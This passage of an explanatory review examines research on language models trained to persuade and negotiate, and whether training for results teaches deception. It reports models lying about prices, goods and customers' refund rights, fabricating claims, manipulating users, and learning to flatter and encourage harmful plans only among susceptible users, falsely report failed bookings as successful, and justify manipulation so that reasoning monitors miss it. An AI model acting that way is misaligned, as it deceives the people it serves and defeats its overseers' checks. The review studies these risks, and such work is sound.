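The gain from imitation is small enough that it could be due to chance. The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points from the reward model on average across the two studies. The paper suggests that their developers' training had already made their replies more consistent, so the drafts the reward model chose from differed less. It also notes that the drafts at each turn all followed the same persuasion strategy, so a reward model that could choose between strategies might do better.

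The developers' own training made a bigger difference than any of this. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. Ten times as much training compute would add an estimated 1.6 points. Personalization added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, whether the model was given the participant's initial opinion and reasons or trained on these along with details such as age and party.

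### More claims, fewer of them true

The researchers also randomly assigned each model a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The most persuasive strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

To see why, they counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that led to more claims tended to persuade better, with each extra claim associated with another 0.30 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

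Extra claims seem to explain only part of the reward model's success. It added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies and may not apply to drafts within one strategy, but the gap between 0.35 and 2.32 is large. The reward model probably also favoured claims that were more relevant or better put.

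A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But most changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, as the table shows in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
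| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation, open models | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Instruction to fabricate information, Llama 405B | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The instruction to use facts and evidence also made the models less accurate. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in the second study and from 82% to 72% in the third.

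The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models persuade. Instructing Llama to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, and across the whole study, false claims had no persuasive effect beyond adding to the total number of claims. But the fabrication test is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

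Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. Conversations under those settings averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one under average settings. The reward model had learned to predict changes of opinion, which could occur whether or not the claims were true.

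### A price negotiator at work

Fliggy, Alibaba's travel company, uses reinforcement learning in a system that bargains with hotels. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that contacts hotel managers and tries to persuade them to adjust their room prices, for example to match competitors. (A different group built the agent that asked for charitable donations.) A call may cover several rooms, each with a selling price, the smaller sum that the hotel receives, and a target. The agent must not confuse these figures, promise too much or use internal jargon.

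The training method, REPO, gives a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three kinds of reward:

- A preference model, trained on 6,632 examples that business staff and language experts helped to label, scores how well a reply matches human preferences.
- A judge model rates style, sensitivity to the manager's feelings, progress, and whether the agent is following the company's procedure.
- Fixed rules check prices, format and forbidden words, mostly by matching patterns in the text.

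Adding the three together would let an agent make up for a poor reply by pleasing the judge. REPO instead lets the judge and the rules scale the preference score up or down:

reward = preference score × (1 ± E ÷ 100)

E is the sum of the judge's score and the rule score, clipped to between −100 and 100. The sign before E is plus when the preference score is positive and minus when it is negative, so a positive E raises the reward in both cases. If E is −50, a preference score of 2 becomes a reward of 1, and a preference score of −2 becomes −3. A well-liked reply earns zero when E is −100, so breaking the rules can cancel its reward but can't make it negative. Training can still discourage such a reply if the agent usually earns more than zero.

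When the agent misbehaves in use, the company can add a rule or change the judge's instructions and retrain it without collecting new preference data. The three rewards are for writing like a good negotiator. None of them is the final price or the hotel's agreement, unlike methods that reward an agent for its share of the surplus.

Three human experts rated 30 real conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained model averaged 3.43, a version trained with GRPO 4.30, and the REPO version 4.63. The company then tested the REPO agent on 9,653 conversations with hotels. The share of rooms with an agreement rose from 19.32% to 25.26%. Zeng and colleagues describe the new rate as comparable to that of human staff.

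The trained model was compared with the company's existing system, an older type that classifies what the hotel manager wants. The other trained models were not stable or compliant enough to launch. The gain therefore reflects replacing the whole system, and we can't tell how much of it came from reinforcement learning.

Much of the improvement may have come from more hotels responding to the agent's first message, which they did in 58.86% of calls, up from 46.72%. Dividing the success rate by the response rate gives 41% for the old system and 43% for the new one. This calculation is rough, because one rate counts rooms and the other counts calls, but it suggests that the new agent was only slightly better at persuading managers who responded.

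### Against debaters and canvassers

The UK AI Security Institute's studies of human influence have involved more than 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). One of the main findings is that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 conversations. They used commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with no special training for persuasion, and instructed them to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier study. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

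The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The table gives effects on opinion in percentage points, relative to a chat about a nonpolitical topic.

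| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it. The figure was 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

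The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them. The tool also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. The debaters improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

Making the AI write less and more slowly made more difference. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The test changed length and speed together, so we don't know which mattered more.

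Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to how many claims it could make. Slowing it down cut the average from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12, and across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. The results for coached debaters fit this explanation less well. Coaching raised their claims by 1.6, or 54%, which implies fewer than five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive than they were. People may have made better use of each claim, or each additional claim may add less.

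Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Using participants' ratings as the reward would therefore do little to discourage false claims.

### Getting people to act

A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in the UK, about eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on another website.

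Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In the first experiment, it also raised donations to the organization behind the petition by £0.08 on average.

The settings that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Samples of 15 and eight are too small to rule out a moderate link. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.5 to +0.5.

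Of the individual strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, and an instruction to combine all the strategies added 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

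A persuader trained with a reward model that predicts changes of opinion would learn to win over opponents with facts, which is not the best way to get supporters to sign. If the goal is an action, the reward should probably depend on that action. PROBE-RPO had a similar problem with its simulated persuadees, where too much weight on their beliefs led to fewer final decisions.

The fundraising test in the comparison with experts involved a small but real decision. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised it by 6.6 pence.

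Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about larger donations. This seems right, because canvassers usually have to persuade strangers to part with their own money, and people may be less careful with a bonus they received minutes earlier. Still, the result shows that the AI's advantage extended beyond the opinions people reported.

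### What a paid conversation can show

The groups in each experiment were paid on similar terms, so payment is unlikely to explain why AI beat canvassers or why a reward model helped Llama. The absolute size of the effects is harder to generalize to ordinary life, because paid participants who have agreed to discuss politics for 14 minutes are already giving a persuader more attention than most people would.

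Participants might also report a change of opinion to please the researchers, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a follow-up to the comparison with experts, 2,782 people rated the same issues again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People had little reason to keep up a pretence for that long, and the AI's remaining effect was still larger than the human persuaders'. In the fundraising test, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

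Short conversations with strangers also leave out relationships that develop over time. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen (2025) reports longer studies in which people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. Repeated contact might make persuasion last longer, or people might learn to discount it, but we can't tell which from the one-off experiments.

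Outside experiments, the main obstacle is getting people to listen. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that had chatbots text voters. Only 1.7% replied. If the chatbots had moved each person who replied by 10 points, the average change among everyone contacted would have been 0.17 points, before any of the effect faded. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes the same argument and cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people. Traditional campaigning costs about $100 per persuaded voter, so AI is cheaper, but by much less than the price of generating text would suggest.

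Tadepalli goes further and concludes that the laboratory results do not carry over to the real world. Some of the evidence for this is weak. Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms and did worse than the polls predicted, but advertisements work differently from conversations, and many other things affect an election. The chatbot's low reply rate shows that it reached few people, but does not show whether it persuaded those who answered.

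There is also some evidence of persuasion among unpaid people. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users, though some used false identities, including that of a rape victim. The people they tried to persuade had asked for counterarguments, so they too were giving the persuader their attention.

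The hotel managers in the REPO test had not volunteered and had their own revenue at stake, which makes them the closest to ordinary counterparts among the people tested here. About three-quarters of the negotiations with them ended without agreement.

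## Does training for results teach deception?

Several of the agents described so far misled their counterparts although nobody told them to. Lewis and colleagues' negotiator feigned interest in items it didn't value, and the buyer that Liu and colleagues rewarded for its share of the surplus falsely gave its limit as $30. Most of the changes that made Hackenburg and colleagues' political persuaders more effective also made their claims less accurate. Rewarding results may cause this, or it may only leave in place what a language model had already picked up from human text. Experiments that compare models before and after training for results suggest that both happen, and that much of the deception predates this training.

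### Withholding, bluffing and lying

Suppose a buyer asks the bicycle seller, whose limit is 60, for the lowest price it would accept. The seller can withhold its limit by declining to answer, bluff about the limit by replying "I can't go below 80", or lie about the goods by saying that the brakes are new when they are ten years old.

Withholding the limit creates no false belief, since the buyer knows that the seller has one and hasn't revealed it. The claim about the brakes is plainly deception. People disagree about whether the bluff is deception.

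One argument for excusing a bluff about a "final" offer is that experienced negotiators expect such offers to move, so the bluff doesn't deceive them. The buyer can also test a bluff by refusing, whereas it may not discover the state of the brakes until after it has paid. The harm from a bluff is also limited, because a buyer with a limit of 100 who believes it and pays 80, when it might have paid 65, still gains from the purchase. A buyer who believes the claim about the brakes may pay 90 for a bicycle that it would otherwise value at 50, and end up worse off than with no deal.

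However, a bluff earns money only by changing what the counterpart believes. Convention excuses it only if both parties know the convention, and language models don't seem to share one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five models play games in which each model announced a move before choosing one. Some models treated the announcements as commitments, while others treated them as nonbinding. In mixed groups, this difference produced earnings gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A person who buys one car every eight years may be at a similar disadvantage with a professional seller.

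If deception means causing a false belief in pursuit of a goal, a successful bluff is deception. It is still less serious than a lie about the goods, so a study that counts the two together can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a measure called *belief misalignment*, which is based on the effect on the listener and so would not count a bluff that nobody believed.

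The categories can also overlap. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), an untrained Claude Opus 4.7 sells a loaf of bread with a limit of $1.32. It tells the buyer that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", and later that it can't go below $2.30, which the buyer pays. The claim about $2.30 is an ordinary bluff, but a buyer who expects sellers to exaggerate their limits may still take the statement about costs as fact.

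### A reward that ignores the method

If a buyer model can get a price of 70 with either an honest argument or a lie, both earn the same outcome reward and training reinforces them equally. If the lie gets a price of 65, training reinforces the lie more.

Suppose an agent reliably earns a reward of 0.4 by being honest. A lie earns 0.6 if the counterpart believes it and 0 if the counterpart catches it and walks away. If the probability of getting caught is p, lying earns 0.6 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 0.4 whenever p is below one third.

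GRPO would learn this from a handful of attempts. If two honest attempts earn 0.4 each and two undetected lies earn 0.6 each, the honest attempts get an advantage of −1 and the lies get +1. Training then discourages honesty, even though the honest attempts earned positive rewards. If the counterpart catches one of the lies and that attempt earns 0, the advantages are +0.23 for each honest attempt, +1.15 for the successful lie and −1.61 for the failed one. The average advantage of the lies is now −0.23, so training discourages lying overall.

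The choice of practice counterpart therefore affects whether training rewards lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested untrained customer-service agents on simulated customers with different levels of trust. Among the 11 models that lied most, wary customers caught 72% of the lies and trusting customers caught 32%. With the payoffs above, a lie would earn an average of 0.17 from wary customers and 0.41 from trusting ones, and only the second figure is slightly better than the payoff for honesty. The untrained agents lied to both groups at about the same rate, 38%. Training on results would reward them for telling the two groups apart and lying only to the trusting customers.

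Outside training, a liar who gets caught may also lose future business. If that loss were worth 0.5, lying would be worthwhile only when the chance of detection was below 18%. But a training conversation usually starts with a counterpart that has no memory of earlier conversations, so the reward doesn't include this loss.

Playing more rounds doesn't guarantee honesty. In one of Shi and colleagues' games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, after it had seen the results. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in all ten rounds. In another game, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses, GPT-5.2 broke its word more often as the rounds went on. These models adapted within a conversation and had no extra training. *Is Lying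 an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) similarly found that untrained agents lied about their plans in a sustainability game, and that a record of past actions made the lies less effective.

### Copying the messages that win

The best-known evidence that competition encourages deception comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models to write sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them.

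The training was not a policy-gradient method. In one version, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In the other, text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. Nobody replied to the messages, so there was no conversation. These are the headline results:

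| Setting | Competitive gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The side effects appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, which is closer to lying about the goods than to bluffing.

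The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The sales and election rows combine results from different training runs. In the sales row, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in misrepresentation comes from Llama with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points in sales. The elections row combines Llama's gain with Qwen's side effects.

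Some of the behaviour was also rare, which the percentage increases don't show. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. With one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that would be about three more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. The increase in social media disinformation is harder to dismiss, since Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about 32 more posts. But with text feedback, Llama's posts became more popular while its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

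Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the improvement in selling carried over from the simulated audience to people. The test did not measure whether the pitches misled anyone.

### Improvement without retraining

An agent can also get better at winning without any change to its weights. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. After a session, it reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. GPT-4o played the client, and a second copy of GPT-4o compared the agents' claims with their profiles.

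The table shows averages for six models, calculated from the paper's figures for each one. The agents had no instructions for or against deception.

| Measure | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns that contain a false claim | 48% | 63% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that agents drift towards deception when they optimize only for winning. All four measures of deception rose, but most sessions contained falsehoods from the start. The agents won six times as many contracts with only about 10% more false claims, so telling more lies can't explain most of their success. They may have told more effective lies or written better bids.

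The researchers also had some agents reflect to become more honest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract. But the auditor counted 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session for Gemini and Kimi K2 in this condition, compared with about 3.7 for agents without such guidance. The researchers interpret this to mean that honest bids need more intense rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. Either the guidance didn't make these agents honest, or the auditor was counting something other than lies.

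Their claim that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations also rests on little data. Agents developed a strategy in one scenario and used it in nine others. Qwen3-Max won in all nine with a deceptive strategy and in 67% of them with an honest one, a difference of about three scenarios.

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a genetic algorithm to search for better ways to change a buyer's emotions during a negotiation. Each candidate was a set of probabilities for moving between seven emotional states, including anger, sadness and neutral. The chosen emotion went into the buyer's prompt, for example as "You feel angry." The reward was the buyer's saving, reduced for slow negotiations, with zero for no deal. The algorithm kept the best candidates, combined and randomly altered them, and repeated the process. After five generations of 20 candidates, the buyers saved more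 than buyers with a fixed emotion or none.

Long and colleagues say that the sellers learned manipulative tactics through this process. One seller threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and others made false claims about demand or the product's condition. But the algorithm changed only the buyers' emotions. The sellers were ordinary language models with no emotional prompts, so the algorithm cannot have taught them these tactics. The paper also gives examples without counting them, so it doesn't show that sellers deceived optimized buyers more often than other buyers.

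In one transcript, a language model acting as the buyer has a target price of $108 for a chandelier but says it can afford only $60. It claims that paying $85 would mean skipping meals, then agrees to $100. The prompt gave it an emotion, but the model made up the story about skipped meals. According to the paper, optimization can produce manipulation just by finding prompts that bring out tactics the model can already use.

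### Bargainers trained on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues provide the most direct test, since they trained bargaining agents with policy gradients and measured honesty before and after. A buyer and a seller haggle over groceries such as rice or soap. In every round, both send a message and a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint once the prices meet or cross. GPT-5.2, which knows both limits, then rates how honest each agent was about its own limit:

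- 0: it lied outright.
- 1: it made misleading claims without technically lying.
- 2: it withheld information but did not mislead.
- 3: it was fairly open.
- 4: it helped the other side even against its own interest.

Five models with no training for the task averaged between 1.11 (Claude Opus 4.7) and about 1.36 (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B). Misleading claims about price limits were therefore normal even without training that rewarded profit.

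They also didn't lead to better deals. In some negotiations, the seller knew both limits while the buyer knew only the range containing the seller's limit. Despite knowing less, the buyer won more of the surplus with all five models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides, the seller got only 29%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the less informed party opened with a more ambitious price and the informed party conceded.

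The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and with CISPO, a related method. The agent negotiated against a frozen copy of the original model, and its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The table compares each trained agent with the original model under that agent's training conditions.

| Trained agent | Method | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in honesty score |
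|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

All four agents got better prices and lower honesty scores. The CISPO seller went furthest, with an average price slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer therefore lost money on a typical deal, and the deal rate fell by 28 percentage points.

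These results are good evidence that training on profit changed how the agents bargained. It is less clear whether it made them say more false things. In an example about a bag of salt, the original seller asks for $5.50 and says it is happy to offer a fair price. After CISPO training in self-play, the seller asks for $7.00 and says it wants a fair price that benefits both parties. The buyer, whose limit is $6.17, pays $6.50. The judge gave the original seller a 2 and the trained one a 0, although neither opening message mentions the seller's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the offers changed while the language stayed bland. Claiming to want a fair price while asking for $7.00 is arguably misleading, but the judge may also have marked the seller down for being greedy.

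The scores of the untrained models raise a similar doubt. When the researchers trained the buyer with GRPO, the untrained seller's honesty score also fell in one condition, by 0.11. The seller may have reacted to a tougher buyer, or the judge may rate everyone lower in a hard negotiation. But whatever lowered the seller's score can't account for the whole drop in the buyer's. When the researchers used raw rewards, instead of ranking them within each group as in the main runs, the GRPO buyer's score still fell by 0.30, while the seller's scores showed no significant change.

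### Training that left lying unchanged

The customer-service study points the other way. Before talking to the customer, the agent must state what the customer is owed. Only agents that answer correctly go on to the conversation, so they can't deny the entitlement out of ignorance. The agent's private instructions then give it a business goal, such as avoiding cash refunds, without mentioning deception. In one case, a customer is owed a refund to a bank card, but the agent invents a rule that a closing account can receive only store credit.

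Across 18 models with no extra training, agents given a sentence about the company's interests lied about what customers were owed in about a quarter of these conversations. Without that business goal, none of the 16 models with published figures lied in more than 2.1%.

The researchers next trained Llama-3.1-8B, which lied in 51% of the test conversations before training. They rewarded either the outcome the company wanted or the one the customer was owed. The table shows how often the model lied afterwards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the better of two recorded conversations more likely relative to the worse one.

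| Training method | Rewarded the company's outcome | Rewarded the customer's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best conversations | 52% | 40% |
| DPO | 50% | 45% |
| GRPO | 53% | 49% |

Only the fall to 40% is statistically significant. Training in the company's favour didn't significantly increase lying, even in separate runs that selected conversations because they contained lies. In those runs, the rate rose from 47% to at most 55%.

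This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The GRPO run had 50 updates with a batch size of 4, far less practice than the price-haggling buyer had. GRPO made no clear difference in the honest direction either, which suggests that the training was too light to change much. For GRPO in the company's favour, the margin of error runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 10. The imitation method also had many more honest successes to imitate, because the untrained model reached the customer's outcome in 49% of its conversations but the company's in only 10%.

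Counting lies can also miss a change in how often they succeed. Training on conversations selected for lying raised the success rate of the model's lies from 41% to 77% in conversations without a business goal. Selecting for honesty raised it to 76%, so selecting for lying doesn't explain the increase. The model rarely lied in these conversations, which makes both figures imprecise.

### How much was already there?

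Most of the misleading behaviour in the bidding, bargaining and customer-service studies was present before the optimization. How much a model deceives at that stage depends on both the model and the kind of deception. GPT-5.5 typically made misleading claims about its price limit when bargaining, but as a customer-service agent it never lied about what a customer was owed, even when its instructions told it to. Its developers' training may have taught it that misleading others about a price limit is acceptable but misleading customers about their rights is not, a distinction many people make. In the customer-service study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given the same business goal as GPT-5.5 and lied to more than half of its customers.

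Training for results does seem to add some deception. The clearest effect of policy-gradient training is on prices and bluffing. The agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained this way became tougher and scored lower for honesty. The evidence that training for results produces more lies about facts comes mainly from El and Zou, who trained models by imitation, and only one of their two models showed a large increase. None of these studies trained a negotiator with policy gradients for long enough to learn new tactics and then counted its lies about the goods separately from its bluffs.

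Starting with an honest model offers some protection, because training can reinforce a lie only after the model has told one. GPT-5.5 told no lies in 192 customer-service conversations with a business goal, but its true rate of lying could still be above 1%. Long training also gives rare lies many chances to appear. A lie that occurred in one conversation in a thousand would have appeared about 30 times in the 30,700 negotiations used to train the price-haggling buyer. If the counterpart believed most of those lies and they led to better prices, each update would make the next lie a little more likely.

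## When does persuasion become manipulation, and what rules apply?

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement or exploiting its weaknesses. An agent can push someone into a bad decision this way without saying anything false. Some cases are clear, but no definition neatly separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion. The laws and company policies that mention manipulation deal mainly with severe harm.

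### A sale with no false statements

Suppose a parent plans to spend about $40 on a child's bicycle helmet. An online shop's agent can offer one for $40 and another for $180, both of which passed the same safety test. Professional riders choose the expensive one because it is lighter. The shop has two left in the child's size, and more will arrive tomorrow.

The agent asks what prompted the purchase, and the parent says the child fell off a bicycle last week. The agent replies that this must have been frightening, and that a head injury can change a child's life. When the parent asks if the $40 helmet is safe, the agent says it "meets the legal minimum" and that professionals choose the other one. It adds that only two are left, and the parent pays $180.

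Every statement is true, but the parent now believes that the expensive helmet protects better and that waiting is risky. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent plane crashes.

Correcting the false beliefs might not be enough. The agent could explain that both helmets passed the same test, then keep mentioning the accident until the parent feels negligent for spending less. A program that checked each statement against the product description would find nothing wrong, and a reward based on the value of the sale would reinforce every message.

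### Four tests and their weak points

One test is covertness, which Carroll and colleagues define as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The parent knows that the shop wants to sell helmets, but probably doesn't know that the agent mentioned head injuries because frightened parents spend more.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This leaves out the common case of a customer who recognizes a high-pressure sale and resents it, but gives in despite being free to leave. It is also unclear how much a person has to know about the influence for it not to be covert. Few people understand how a language model chooses its words, so on a strict reading almost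 all of its influence is covert.

Another test is whether the influence bypasses reasoning, but emotion often belongs in a good decision. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may tell smokers nothing new, yet Carroll and colleagues note that the pictures don't seem clearly manipulative. Fear of a head injury is a good reason to buy a helmet, though not to buy the more expensive of two equally safe ones.

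*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements. Using the parent's recent fright to persuade them fits this definition well. But honest persuasion also involves finding out what matters to someone. PROBE-RPO's persuader starts by asking what worries the other person, and the answer might reveal an objection it can resolve or a fear it can exploit.

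The last test is harm to the person's interests. Under this test, some influence that works through a weakness but arguably does good would not count as manipulation. Making organ donation the default, for example, greatly increases registrations because opting out takes effort. Under one definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. In bargaining, whether there is harm therefore depends on what would have happened instead. A bicycle buyer with a limit of 100 who pays 90 under pressure is 10 better off than with no deal, but 15 worse off than with a milder seller who would have accepted 75.

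Carroll and colleagues also consider incentives and intent. A system has an incentive to manipulate if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Researchers can inspect a reward, but they have no agreed way to measure intent. A model trained to persuade always has an incentive to influence people, so its trainer needs to know whether manipulation gets more reward than honest argument, and with which people.

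### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Conversations lasted one or two turns. In each cycle, they trained the model on the ratings of its latest conversations.

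Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. When a hidden error stopped a travel booking, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted approval for it.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having most users react sensibly. Each user had a short background that made them seem gullible, dependent on the chatbot, or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice.

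Suppose ordinary users approve of 80% of honest advice and 20% of flattery, while susceptible users approve of 20% of honest advice and 90% of flattery.

| Policy | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.788 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.214 |
| Flatters only susceptible users | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

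The model reads the user's background before it replies, so it can treat users differently. In conversations with susceptible users, flattery earns far better ratings, and training reinforces it there. The average rises by only 0.014, which a developer could easily miss.

Williams and colleagues found the same effect when the two groups' backgrounds differed in ways other than stating that a user was gullible. A negotiator could presumably learn from similar clues, such as a buyer mentioning that they are in a hurry. The untrained customer-service agents described earlier did not single out trusting customers, so training may add this kind of targeting.

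One of the two remedies the researchers tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Even without this remedy, the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language.

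The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A question such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" can do this without containing a lie that a filter could catch.

The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when it also included a plan to manipulate the user. A monitor that looked only for openly malicious plans would miss most of these cases.

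The study shows what can happen when a model is trained on exploitable feedback, but not how common such feedback is, because the researchers designed the susceptible users. It also leaves open whether longer conversations lead to more manipulation. Carroll and colleagues expect longer horizons to create more opportunities for it, since a system can change a person gradually. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained over as many as 10 steps instead of one or two, but they attribute this to unstable training.

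### Hidden goals and human decisions

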